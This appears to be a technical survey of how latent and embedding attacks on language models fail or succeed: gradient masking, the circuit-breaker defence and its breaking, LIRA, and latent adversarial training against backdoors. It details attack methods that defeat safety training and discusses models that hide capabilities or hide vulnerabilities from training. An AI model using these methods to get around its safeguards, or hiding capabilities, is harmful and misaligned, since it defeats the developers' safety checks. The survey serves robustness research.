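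Llama models use a smooth gate function, SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which never has a long stretch of exactly zero slope. In this example, though, SiLU is worse than ReLU because it sends PGD in the wrong direction. SiLU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs and slopes downward at x = −3. If it replaces ReLU in the formula, the score starts at −6.4 and PGD can raise it by moving away from the gate. With ε = 5, PGD ends at u·h = −5 with a score of −5.03, while the opposite side of the ball has a score of 12.6.

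The gate is a simple version of the RSA-2048 switch that a commenter imagined under Jermyn's post, *Latent Adversarial Training*. Every prompt without the factors leaves u·h near zero. The commenter proposed replacing the cap on each edit with a total budget, which the Surgeon could use for a few large edits. In the gate example, a budget of 5 is large enough, but the gradient doesn't indicate where to use it. Jermyn also suggested that the Surgeon could try random edits and keep the promising ones. When the score is flat, no edit looks more promising than another, so this search is as hopeless as the random starts.

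The same commenter related the problem to another reader's concern that bad behaviour might not be a continuous function of the activations. But continuity is not enough for PGD to succeed, because the gate's score is continuous and PGD still fails.

One repair is to run the real gate forwards but compute the gradient as if a closed ReLU had a slope of 0.01, much as backward-pass approximation does in attacks on image defences. The gradient is then 0.1u, which points in the direction that opens the gate. If the attacker also rescales each step to a fixed length of 0.5, ten steps reach u·h = 5 and find the bad behaviour. With ε = 2 the same attack stops at u·h = 2, where the score is still −5, so the repaired search distinguishes the vulnerable case from the robust one. But a real model has many thousands of gates, most of them irrelevant to the harm, and a false slope on all of them might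 obscure the useful direction. The other repair is to start from activations at which the gate is already open or nearly open. This requires a prompt that produces such activations, and nobody has one in the RSA-2048 case.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) measured flat regions in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, though not with a latent attack. They moved the last token's activation after the first layer in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another, and measured how much the final layer's output changed. For dissimilar prompts, the output changed little near either end and jumped in between. The jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, whereas in untrained models the output changed almost linearly. They also found a smoother jump when they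 intervened after the seventh layer of one model. Gemma models were an exception to the pattern.

Hundreds or thousands of gates usually changed sign when an activation crossed one of these boundaries, so a single closed gate does not explain a real plateau. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that later layers pull a perturbed activation back towards a natural state, and that steering (adding a fixed vector to change a model's behaviour) works by pushing the activation across a boundary. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) measures a plateau's width as the smallest angle an early activation must turn through to change the output by more than a set amount.

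A plateau provides real robustness while the ε-ball stays inside it. It becomes a masking problem if the ball extends past the boundary and the slope inside does not lead there. The plateaus were measured, but their effect on latent attacks is inferred, because none of these experiments ran PGD on a harmful completion. The slope on a plateau is also small but not zero, so an attack with rescaled steps could follow it if it points the right way. Some behaviours are less stable. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-7B, the largest push that kept accuracy on a multiplication task within five points was 1% of the residual stream's length.

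### Loss saturation

A gradient can also vanish where the model turns scores into probabilities, as it did in defensive distillation. Let zᵢ be the score for token i and pᵢ its probability. An untargeted attack raises the loss on the good token y, which is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Differentiating with respect to the perturbation, and using the fact that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

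∇L = Σᵢ pᵢ∇zᵢ − ∇z_y = Σ pᵢ∇(zᵢ − z_y), summed over all i other than y

Each term in the gradient contains the probability of a wrong token, and these probabilities sum to 1 − p_y. When the model is nearly certain of y, they are all tiny, and so is the gradient.

A targeted attack lowers the loss on a chosen bad token t. The same steps give

∇(−log p_t) = Σ pᵢ∇(zᵢ − z_t), summed over all i other than t

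In the targeted attack, the sum in the gradient includes the good token y, whose probability is close to 1, so the gradient is approximately ∇(z_y − z_t) and does not shrink. It approaches zero only as p_t approaches 1, when the attack has already succeeded. If the logit of y exceeds that of its only rival, t, by 20, the weight on ∇(z_y − z_t) is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ in the untargeted attack and almost exactly 1 in the targeted one.

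A targeted loss does not help in a flat region, though. If the target t becomes likely only when a closed gate opens, even the gradient of its logit, ∇z_t, contains no information about the gate.

For a single token, saturation shrinks the untargeted gradient without changing its direction, so with unlimited numerical precision it would not affect an attack that rescales its steps. Across a completion of many tokens, saturation also changes the direction. The later words of a standard refusal are nearly certain given the earlier ones, so they add almost nothing to the gradient. Most of the gradient comes from the few positions where the model is undecided, perhaps between two polite ways to decline. An attack can then raise its loss by changing the wording of the refusal. This follows from the formula, but nobody has measured how often it happens in latent attacks.

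In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured how extreme confidence affects text classifiers. A model is miscalibrated when its stated confidence does not match how often it is right. The team divided the scores of a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative by a very small temperature, which raised its average confidence from 97% to 99.98%. Every adversarial example remained, as in defensive distillation, but accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones, rose from 17.8% to 54.4%.

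The same illusion of robustness also appeared in models that nobody had deliberately miscalibrated. One adversarial training method, DDi-AT, produced a classifier with 99.97% confidence and 56.5% accuracy under TextFooler. The illusion came from an implementation detail that rescaled every training gradient to the same length. Adding this rescaling to ordinary PGD training, which otherwise showed no illusion, produced a large one.

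The repair is to choose a temperature that makes the model's confidence sensible on ordinary data, attack this adjusted copy, and test the resulting examples on the original model. Raina and colleagues call this calibration:

| Classifier | TextFooler | TextFooler after calibration | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8% | 17.8% | 20.1% | 20.1% |
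| Ordinary training, made overconfident | 54.4% | 17.8% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| DDi-AT | 56.5% | 18.4% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| PGD training | 19.9% | 19.9% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| PGD training with rescaled gradients | 58.0% | 17.7% | 67.0% | 25.7% |

Calibration was not always enough. When the researchers made a classifier extremely unsure of its predictions, its accuracy under DeepWordBug, an attack that alters individual characters, rose to 32.2%, and calibration only lowered it to 31.5%. Searching directly for the temperature at which the attack did best lowered it to 22.0%. Adversarial examples made on the ordinary classifier were a poor substitute, still leaving DDi-AT with 48.5% accuracy.

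To see how the search went wrong, Raina and colleagues compared how attacks ranked the words of a review by importance before and after they made the model overconfident. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree, was 0.28 for one attack and 0.29 for TextFooler. With only two labels, changing the temperature should not change how the words rank by the effect of deleting them, so rounding probably scrambled the rankings.

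These attacks mostly rank words by how much they change the model's output probabilities rather than by following gradients, and the classifiers are far smaller than chat models and have a different design. The experiment shows that confidence alone can make a search over a language model's inputs fail. Extending this result to latent attacks on models that write text is an inference, although a model trained hard to refuse is an obvious candidate for the same problem. An evaluator can use the same fix there by attacking the adjusted copy and then generating text from the original.

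Sheshadri and colleagues largely avoid saturation by optimizing the attack toward a harmful completion as well as away from a refusal. They also tried untargeted LAT, which did about as well as targeted LAT against some jailbreaks and much worse against others. The attacker's loss clearly matters, but this comparison does not show that saturation caused the difference.

### Normalization and scale

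In most current language models, each layer begins by rescaling its input to a standard length, and the model does so once more before it computes the scores. The next layer's computation therefore depends on the direction of the activation vector and hardly at all on its length. A perturbation of length ε can turn a vector of length ‖h‖ by at most

arcsin(ε/‖h‖)

With ε = 5, an attacker can rotate a hidden vector of length 50 by at most 5.7 degrees, and one of length 500 by at most 0.57 degrees. The same bound therefore gives the attacker a tenth as much influence over direction where the vectors are ten times longer.

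Normalization also shrinks the gradient. The derivative of h/‖h‖ is proportional to 1/‖h‖, so a vector ten times longer passes back a gradient about ten times smaller. PGD with a fixed step size η then takes a step about ten times shorter, and a step of any given length rotates the longer vector about ten times less. Together, these effects make each PGD step rotate the longer vector about a hundred times less.

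These two effects call for different conclusions. If the limit on the angle keeps every harmful state outside the ball, PGD correctly finds none, and the mistake is treating a small bound as a demanding one. If a harmful state lies inside the ball but PGD runs out of steps before reaching it, the search has failed. Rescaling each step to a set fraction of ε fixes the search but doesn't make the bound more demanding. To reveal an undemanding bound, the evaluator has to report ε at each layer as an angle or as a fraction of the activation's length.

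*Angular Steering* (2025) reports that vector lengths grow exponentially with depth in every model it tests, at different rates even within one family of models. But in the model studied in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the average length fell from 410.8 at layer 27 to 285.2 at layer 28. At layer 26 it was about 320, and a perturbation of length 5 would turn a vector of that length by less than one degree.

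Steering experiments give a rough comparison for the size of a latent attack. The main experiments in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* added vectors between 46% and 93% as long as the average activation at the same layer. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* used 12% or less, which was enough to change what a model writes, and cites earlier work in which the added vector was nearly ten times as long as the activation. Adding a vector 12% as long as an activation can turn it by almost 7 degrees. PGD may need much less because steering vectors are not optimized for each prompt, but a latent attack limited to 1% or 2% of the activation's length is a mild test by comparison.

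Jermyn wanted the cap on the Surgeon's edits to depend on the Agent's weights rather than be fixed. He suggested estimating the largest activation the weights could produce by multiplying together the largest eigenvalue of each layer (the most that the layer can stretch a vector without turning it). This is a worst-case estimate and could be far larger than any activation real text produces. An evaluator can also test separately how changing an activation's length and changing its direction affect the model. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) does this for steering, comparing changes of direction, length and both in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

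The lengths were measured in language models, and the limit on the angle follows from geometry. It is not known how often a poorly scaled step has made a published latent attack fail.

### Numerical precision and step size

Researchers often run large models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 4 and 8 are 1/32 (about 0.031) apart. Adding less than half that gap to a number in this range usually leaves it unchanged.

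An activation vector of length 500 with 4,096 components has a typical component of 500/64, or 7.8. A PGD step of length 0.5, spread evenly, changes each component by 0.0078, which is half the change needed to survive rounding to bfloat16. If the program stores the perturbed activation in bfloat16 and updates it in place, most of every step is lost to rounding, and a thousand steps may achieve no more than one. If it stores the perturbation δ separately, the steps accumulate, but the model's output may not change until about the third step. Even with a complete perturbation of length 5, rounding can alter the perturbation by up to 20% in a typical component.

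Rounding also makes saturation worse. The largest bfloat16 number below 1 is about 0.996, so any probability above 0.998 rounds to exactly 1. The term p_y − 1 in the untargeted gradient then becomes zero while the small probabilities of the other tokens stay nonzero, so the gradient is both small and wrong in direction. Computing the loss in 32-bit arithmetic prevents this until the good token's logit leads by about 17.

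In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied rounding errors in the gradients used to attack image classifiers. To limit the effect of these errors, they divide all the class scores by the gap between the top two, then multiply them by a factor chosen to keep the gradient large compared with the rounding error. They recompute this factor at every step because the scores change during the attack.

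For most of the CIFAR-10 defences they tested, the repair lowered robust accuracy by only one to three percentage points compared with PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p_y. For one defence, neural level sets, robust accuracy fell from 79.12% to 40.12%. An older loss by Carlini and Wagner, which compares scores directly without turning them into probabilities, gave 40.07%. Fixing the factor at 1 gave 40.15%, so the theoretically best factor improved the attack very little there. Rescaling the scores also changes how much weight each rival class receives, so we can't attribute the drop to rounding alone. Still, a developer who ran only the standard attack on this defence would have reported almost twice the robust accuracy measured with the repair.

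This literature has no comparable measurement for latent attacks on language models, so the bfloat16 example is a calculation, not an experimental finding. An evaluator can easily check whether low precision is hindering the attacks by keeping δ, the loss and the perturbed activations in 32-bit numbers, rerunning some of the failed attacks, and seeing whether the loss falls further. Any perturbation found this way still needs to be tested at the precision the model will run in.

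A badly chosen step size can make a search fail even when the gradient is accurate. Sixteen steps of length 0.1 can move a perturbation at most 1.6, so in the gate example they would miss the bad state at 3.5. Steps much longer than ε carry the perturbation from one side of the ball to another, past any narrow harmful region. Yu and colleagues begin with steps of 2ε and shrink them to zero over 100 iterations. Trying several step sizes will usually reveal the problem.

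### The wrong objective

Everything so far concerns an attack that fails to minimize its loss. An attack can also find the lowest loss in the ball and still miss the bad behaviour, because the loss measures something other than that behaviour. The gradients then work and the optimizer gap for that loss is zero, so more steps and better starting points won't help.

Targeted attacks usually score a fixed text one token at a time, with the correct earlier tokens supplied each time. Suppose the text has 50 tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.01 and each later token a probability of 0.99 given the earlier ones. The average loss is about 0.10 per token, which looks nearly perfect. But when the model writes freely, it starts the harmful answer only once in a hundred attempts. Nearly all of the loss comes from the first token, which can't be seen from the average alone.

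A target can also be too easy to reach, such as a stock compliant opening. If PGD reaches it and the rest of the response is harmless, the evaluator records a failed attack, although another perturbation in the ball might have led to a harmful answer. Longer targets reduce this risk, but they may not match how the attacked model would word a harmful answer. Sheshadri and colleagues took their harmful completions from Zephyr-7B-Beta, a different model from the ones they trained, so a perturbed model could give a harmful answer in its own words and still have a high loss on Zephyr's completion.

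The attack can also perturb the wrong place. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt's token positions, because the attacker and the model train on different completions of the same prompt. Only attention carries information between token positions in a transformer, so these perturbations reach the later words of an answer only through attention in the layers above the perturbed one. At layer 30 of a 32-layer model, few such layers remain. A model that changes its answer halfway through might resist every perturbation of this kind and still fail if the attacker could also perturb the activations at the answer's token positions. Sheshadri and colleagues found that attacking several layers usually worked better than attacking one, and Gu and colleagues' results depended heavily on the layer, so a failed attack at one location is little evidence of robustness at others.

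To fix the objective, the evaluator has to try several target texts, layers and sets of positions, generate complete responses under the perturbation, and judge those responses. The judge can also be wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues read responses themselves and estimated that, in some cases, most of the jailbreaks their automatic grader marked as successful were false positives.

A wrong objective makes an attack weak and misleads an evaluator in the same way as gradient masking, but it is not masking, because the model's gradients are not the problem. When gradients are masked, a better search finds a lower value of the same loss, whereas with a wrong objective the loss may already be as low as it can go while the responses remain harmless.

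| Cause | Symptom | Repair | Evidence in language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat region | Gradient near zero at the start; random starts all end at the same poor loss | Substitute slope for closed gates; start from activations of other prompts | Plateaus measured by Janiak and colleagues; effect on latent attacks inferred |
| Loss saturation | Untargeted gradient tiny while the model is almost certain of its answer | Targeted loss; temperature adjustment | Measured in text classifiers by Raina and colleagues; inferred for latent attacks |
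| Normalization and scale | The same ε works at early layers and fails at late ones | Steps as a fraction of ε; bound as an angle or a fraction of activation length | Activation lengths measured; effect on latent attacks inferred |
| Low precision | Loss unchanged after a step; results differ in 32-bit arithmetic | 32-bit perturbation and loss; rescaled scores | Inferred; measured in image classifiers by Yu and colleagues |
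| Poor step size | Perturbation never reaches the surface of the ball, or the loss jumps about | Several step sizes; steps that shrink over time | Inferred from how PGD works |
| Wrong objective or location | Low loss with harmless responses, or results that change with the target, layer or position | Judge full responses; vary targets, layers and positions | Effects of layer and attacker's loss measured; mismatch between target text and free response inferred |

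## The circuit breaker defence and its re-evaluation

Circuit breakers are a defence that trains a language model to become incoherent when it starts to produce harmful content. In 2024 the defence's designers reported that it resisted most embedding attacks, even when the perturbation could be any size. Later that year Schwinn and Geisler broke it on every request they tested. They changed the attack's search, its starting point and how they counted successes, and each of these changes supports a different conclusion.

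### How the defence works

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argue that ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse but leaves the harmful ability intact behind the refusal. They therefore train on the activations that accompany harmful text. The training data has a harmful set, which often contains only the harmful answer without the request, and a retain set of ordinary conversations and refusals. Write h₀(x) for the original model's activations on text x at a chosen layer, and h(x) for those of the model in training. The two losses are:

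rerouting loss: L_s = ReLU(cos(h₀(x), h(x))), for x in the harmful set

retain loss: L_r = ‖h₀(x) − h(x)‖₂, for x in the retain set

The rerouting loss turns the activations on harmful text away from their original direction. Its ReLU makes the loss zero once the activations are at a right angle to that direction, where the cosine is 0. The retain loss keeps the activations on other text close to their original values. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses, with all the weight on rerouting at first and equal weights by the end. Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one GPU.

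Unlike latent adversarial training, circuit breaker training does not use an attacker, so the model cannot have learned to defeat a particular training attack. Any gradient masking would have to be a side effect. One possible cause is that activations often grow dramatically in length once the circuit breaker triggers, as Zou and colleagues found. Because of normalization, this growth could slow an attack that takes fixed-size steps, though that is a guess from the geometry, not a measured effect.

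### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested the defence on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B using harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. A classifier judged the responses, and the researchers checked the results by hand. All but two of the attacks changed only text.

The embedding attack added a block of freely chosen vectors to the embedded prompt and optimized them to make the model begin with a stock agreeable opening. The representation attack found the main direction in which activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts at each of ten layers, then added it to the activations while the model wrote. The table gives the success rates of both attacks and of PAIR, a text attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

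| Attack | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Representation attack | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| PAIR (text only) | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |

On the Mistral model with circuit breakers, PAIR succeeded more often than the unbounded embedding attack. Every prompt is itself a sequence of embeddings, so an attacker who can choose any vectors should do at least as well as one limited to words. The comparison is not exact, because PAIR rewrites the whole request and the embedding attack only adds to it, but the result still suggests that the embedding attack was poorly optimized.

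The low success rates of the representation attack are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear, because the attack adds the same direction for every request and does no search. They show that one direction per layer fails but provide little evidence about the rest of the space. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studies models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A fixed edit to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden ability in an ordinary locked model. After circuit-breaker training, the same edit recovered −11%, meaning the model did slightly worse than before. But the ability was still there, since the password still unlocked it, and removing the weights added by the circuit-breaker training restored the ordinary lock. The paper limits its claim to the fixed edits it tested and notes that embedding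 attacks optimized for each input do break circuit breakers.

Zou and colleagues also attacked a model that accepts images, using PGD with ε = 32/255 and 1,000 steps. Circuit breakers reduced harmful compliance from 91.0% to 14.3%. Zou and colleagues presented this as robustness that defences for image classifiers had not achieved without a large loss of accuracy. This attack also optimized for a response that begins by agreeing to the request, so the same doubts about the objective apply.

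### Why Schwinn and Geisler doubted the result

Schwinn and colleagues had already warned about this kind of mistake in a 2023 workshop paper, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*. They argued that faulty evaluations had repeatedly overstated the robustness of new defences, and showed that the same could easily happen with language models.

The low attack success rate against circuit breakers looked suspicious because, in other fields, a continuous attack with no limit on its size should always succeed. For example, unlimited changes to a picture of a cat can turn it into a picture of a dog. Schwinn and Geisler acknowledged that this might not carry over directly to language models. A model that had truly lost the ability to write some harmful text might have no input that produces it. The low success rate was therefore a reason to check the attack, but it didn't prove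 that the attack was flawed.

The re-evaluation changed the optimizer and starting point of the embedding attack. It then also changed the success criterion, judging up to 20 generations per request and counting the request as broken if any was harmful.

| Test of the models with circuit breakers | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding attack (Zou and colleagues) | 15.7% | 9.6% |
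| New optimizer and starting point (Schwinn and Geisler) | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with up to 20 generations judged | 100% | 100% |

### What each change shows

The new optimizer suggests that the original attack's search failed. If the new optimizer reaches a lower value of the same loss, the original attack missed harmful embeddings it could have found. The new attack also followed gradients, so the gradients were still usable with circuit breakers in place. This failure is milder than the closed gate discussed earlier, where no step size would have helped. The defence still made the search harder, since the original attack worked well on the same two models without circuit breakers.

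The new starting point partly compensates for a flaw in the attack's objective. The loss rewards only an affirmative opening to the response, but circuit breakers are designed to act later, once harmful content begins. Because the loss does not cover that later text, its content depends heavily on where the search began, and a better start can lead to embeddings that keep the model on topic. A new start can also make the search easier by placing it in a region with better gradients.

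Schwinn and Geisler's published table does not separate the effect of the optimizer from that of the starting point, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 15.7% to 57.2% came from a better search and how much from a better match between the loss and the behaviour. Running the new optimizer from the old starting point, and recording the loss as well as the responses, would have answered this.

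Judging 20 generations is a different kind of change. If each generation is harmful with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 is harmful is

1 − (1 − q)²⁰

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64% for q = 0.05 and 99% for q = 0.2. A request can therefore count as broken even when a single attempt usually fails, without any improvement in the attack. About half of the total rise on each model came with this step, 43 percentage points on Mistral and 48 on Llama, although the split might differ if the changes were made in another order.

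The looser criterion is reasonable for this attacker, because anyone who can feed vectors into a model can also generate 20 answers and keep the worst. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) argues that judging a single output overstates robustness in general. It reports that adding repeated sampling to existing attacks raised their success rates by up to 37%, and that many common optimization strategies had little effect on how harmful the outputs were. But a figure from 20 generations is not comparable with one from a single generation, and 20 generations give the judge 20 chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs would flag at least one of 20 harmless outputs about a third of the time. Gibberish that follows an agreeable opening is the kind of output it could wrongly flag.

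The same attack reached 100% on three other models, which supports the expectation that unbounded embedding attacks nearly always succeed. Because every model failed, the test cannot show whether circuit breakers make a model more robust than the others. Schwinn and Geisler refuted the reported resistance to embedding attacks, but they did not measure how large a perturbation the attacker needs, and they attacked the embeddings rather than a hidden layer. A model with circuit breakers could still have a larger safety margin than an ordinary one under a bounded latent attack.

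### Later tests on text

Zou and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In their results table, they call the embedding attack an unrealistically strong threat model. This is a fair objection for a chat service, where users can send only text, but it is less persuasive for models whose weights anyone can download. In either case, the objection is about whether the attack matters and has no bearing on whether the reported success rates were right.

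Later papers mostly treat the defence as effective against prompt attacks but weak against embedding attacks. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) summarizes it this way, citing Schwinn and Geisler. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) tested a generator of adversarial suffixes (strings of tokens added to a request) on a version of Llama 2 7B with circuit breakers. The attack succeeded on none of the first 100 requests, and then on 10 of 520 in a larger set.

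Some of that resistance to text attacks also came from attacks optimising the wrong objective. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) kept a standard token-level attack but, instead of targeting a fixed agreeable opening, used an objective based on the harmfulness of the model's own responses. Success on Llama 3 with circuit breakers rose from 2% to 23%, and reached 50% on a subset of the requests. This is cleaner evidence than the embedding results, because the paper compares two objectives for the same type of search. It suggests the fixed opening was a poor target for this defence in particular. The defended model often began to stutter late in its answers, so some of the successful attacks may have produced poor text.

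### An embedding attacker with restrictions

By 2025 the problem had reversed, because embedding attacks had become too strong to be useful for comparing defences. Easley and Farquhar's *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes LIRA, a defence that trains a model to represent a harmful instruction the way it represents a similar one that it handles safely. An extended version, AdLIRA, alternates this training with rounds in which the model's early layers learn to get around the defence. This resembles latent adversarial training, but the attacker changes weights and is not confined to an ε-ball.

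Easley and Farquhar distrust geometric assumptions such as the one behind the rerouting loss. They built backdoored models in which the average activations for very different behaviours had a cosine similarity above 0.99, while those for the same behaviour in two contexts could have a cosine similarity near 0 or −1. They trained some of these models specifically to separate directions from behaviour, so the result shows that such representations are possible, not that they are typical. Still, it means that rotating an activation by 90 degrees does not guarantee a change in behaviour.

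Their embedding attack starts from a harmful request and adjusts its embeddings for 500 steps, aiming for the first 16 tokens of a harmful answer. They restrict it in two ways:

- The attacker controls only a share of each embedding's components, from 1/32 up to all of them. For Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with embeddings of 3,584 components, the smallest share is 112.
- Any component of the gradient smaller than a threshold becomes zero. The threshold is 0.000002 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.00001 for the smaller Gemma 2 2B.

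They call the threshold essential because, without it, embedding attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods", including their own. The table shows success rates when the threshold stays in place and the attacker controls every component.

| Model | Ordinary safety training | Circuit breakers | LIRA | AdLIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.9% | 52.3% | 18.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.3% | 93.7% | 75.0% | 49.2% |
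| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.8% | 65.6% | 40.6% | 28.1% |

On Gemma 2 9B, circuit breakers made almost no difference even to this weakened attack. Easley and Farquhar trained the circuit-broken models themselves, starting from different models than the original ones, so their figures are not a replication of Schwinn and Geisler's, but they support the same conclusion. The judge, another language model, could classify a response as nonsense. Easley and Farquhar included this option partly because a judge without it might count a circuit-broken model's gibberish as harmful.

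Limiting the components shrinks the set of perturbations available to the attacker, so a failed attack is at least some evidence that the model is robust to that smaller set. The threshold leaves every perturbation available but stops the optimizer from following small gradients, artificially creating an obstacle that evaluators normally try to avoid.

The threshold can also favour one defence over another. Suppose two models have equally harmful embeddings in the same places, but typical gradient components are 0.00001 on the first and 0.000001 on the second. With a threshold of 0.000002, the attack proceeds normally on the first model and hardly moves on the second. An attack that rescaled its steps would work equally well on both. A defence that only shrinks gradients would therefore score well, and Easley and Farquhar do not report the gradient sizes needed to rule this out for LIRA.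 The threshold is also five times higher for Gemma 2 2B than for Gemma 2 9B, so AdLIRA's much better result on the smaller model may partly reflect a weaker attack.

Some evidence suggests that LIRA's advantage is at least partly real. All the defences on a given model faced the same threshold, and on Gemma 2 9B, AdLIRA blocked more attacks with every component exposed than the alternatives did with 1/32 exposed. AdLIRA also did best against PEZ, an attack that must end in real tokens. PEZ succeeded on 1.5% of requests against AdLIRA, compared with 22.2% against circuit breakers and 57.1% against ordinary safety training. However, PEZ also follows gradients, so the same masking could weaken it.

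Easley and Farquhar considered an ordinary geometric bound and rejected it. In successful unrestricted attacks, the altered embeddings had almost the same length and direction as the originals, so they thought such a bound could do little to control the attack's strength. But this also suggests that the harmful embeddings lie close to the original prompt, which would make a very small ε a meaningful test. An evaluator could shrink ε until attacks begin to fail and compare that distance across defences. If the aim is to limit how finely the attacker can set each number, as their explanation suggests, rounding the perturbation to a coarse grid would do that directly and leave the gradients intact.

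## Does latent adversarial training remove vulnerabilities or hide them from its attack?

In latent adversarial training (LAT), the training loss falls when the inner attack fails, whether or not harmful perturbations remain. In the comments on Jermyn's 2022 post, *Latent Adversarial Training*, several people argued over whether to expect LAT to remove vulnerabilities or hide them from the attack.

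### The "encrypted" objection

Jermyn had considered whether an Agent's computations might be "encrypted", meaning that the Surgeon could not control the Agent's output by editing its internal state. He thought this unlikely in a model that was not trying to deceive anyone. A commenter, Jozdien, asked why LAT wouldn't push even an honest model towards encryption, since encryption would also defeat the Surgeon. In a follow-up comment, "encrypted" meant only that the bad circuit was just beyond what the Surgeon could identify. Training might favour hiding the circuit more when the Surgeon is weaker.

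Casper replied that he generally didn't expect this. He argued that a model could actively encrypt its internals only if it knew its own activations and could manipulate them. That would require gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences its own training, and he considered this hard. In another reply, someone who appears to be Jermyn conceded that LAT does push a model's internals to become harder to attack, but hoped that true robustness would be easier to learn than encryption, because a robust model only has to recognize that it shouldn't act on a rogue thought such as "kill people".

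Casper's argument makes deliberate encryption unlikely, but training can reward defeating an attack without any intent on the model's part. In catastrophic overfitting, for example, image classifiers trained against a one-step attack learn to mislead it. The derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere, so no term in the classifier's update rewards misleading the next attack, yet the classifiers learn to do it anyway. Jermyn's procedure also lacks such a term, because it treats the Surgeon's edit as a constant when it updates the Agent, but the image classifiers show that this doesn't rule out the same failure.

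The gate example from earlier shows how this can happen. Let the gate's threshold t be a weight that training can change:

harm score = 10 · ReLU(u·h − t) − 5

Suppose that u·h = 0 on the training prompt, ε = 5 and t = −0.1, so the gate is slightly open. PGD follows the gradient to u·h = 5, where the score is 46. The trainer holds that perturbation fixed and lowers the score by raising t. It could also shrink the factor of 10, but a gradient step that raises t by 0.1 lowers that factor by only about 0.05. Once t passes 0, the gate is closed at the starting point, so PGD gets no gradient and returns the unperturbed state, with a score of −5. Training then no longer pushes t higher, although a perturbation of length 5 would still give a score of almost 45, and removing the vulnerability would require raising t to 4.5.

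Real training uses many prompts, and some will start with the gate further open. If u·h ranges up to 2, training keeps raising t until it passes 2, which is still too low because the prompt with u·h = 2 needs a threshold of 6.5. The example shows that hiding is possible under ordinary gradient descent, but not how often it happens in a network with billions of weights. PGD training on images mostly produced real robustness, which supports the hope in the reply to Jozdien.

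If hiding depends on the weakness of the attacker, the settings of the training attack matter, and they are modest. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) trains its LAT model against 16 PGD steps with ε = 6 and a learning rate of 0.001. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses eight steps with ε = 2 and the same learning rate. An attack that starts from zero and takes plain gradient steps would reach a perturbation of size ε only if the gradient's average length were at least 375 in the first case and 250 in the second. The Adam optimizer, which changes each component by roughly the learning rate at every step, would move a vector of 4,096 components by only about 1.0 in 16 steps and 0.5 in eight. Depending on the optimizer and starting point, a model may therefore have trained against a much smaller region than its stated ε suggests.

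*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports that increasing the training ε lowers the success rate of attacks on the trained model, with clearly diminishing returns beyond ε = 1. Little vulnerability may have remained by that point, but a training attack too weak to make use of a larger ε would produce the same pattern.

### Backdoors with known triggers

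A backdoor with a known trigger gives the clearest evidence of whether LAT removes a vulnerability, because the test needs no optimizer. The experimenter puts the trigger in the prompt and judges the model's response. If LAT had only made the backdoor harder for PGD to find, the trigger would still work.

Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each of their models, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. They compared latent adversarial training (LAT) with adversarial training on inputs or embeddings and with random latent perturbations. For an ImageNet classifier, half of the triggers were patches pasted onto the picture and half were natural features that some pictures already contained. LAT improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resistance to the triggers by 68% more than adversarial training for the patches, but only 1.5% more for the natural features. For a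 text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the advantage was 1.0%.

The results on Llama 2 7B were contradictory. Each backdoor made the model produce a nonsense string in response to a keyword. LAT removed the same backdoors better than embedding-space adversarial training when the researchers fine-tuned on one dataset of conversations, but worse when they used another. In some runs, even random perturbations left a backdoor more entrenched. The comparisons also somewhat favour LAT, because the researchers tried several layers and kept one that gave high accuracy and robustness, while adversarial training on inputs has no layer to choose.

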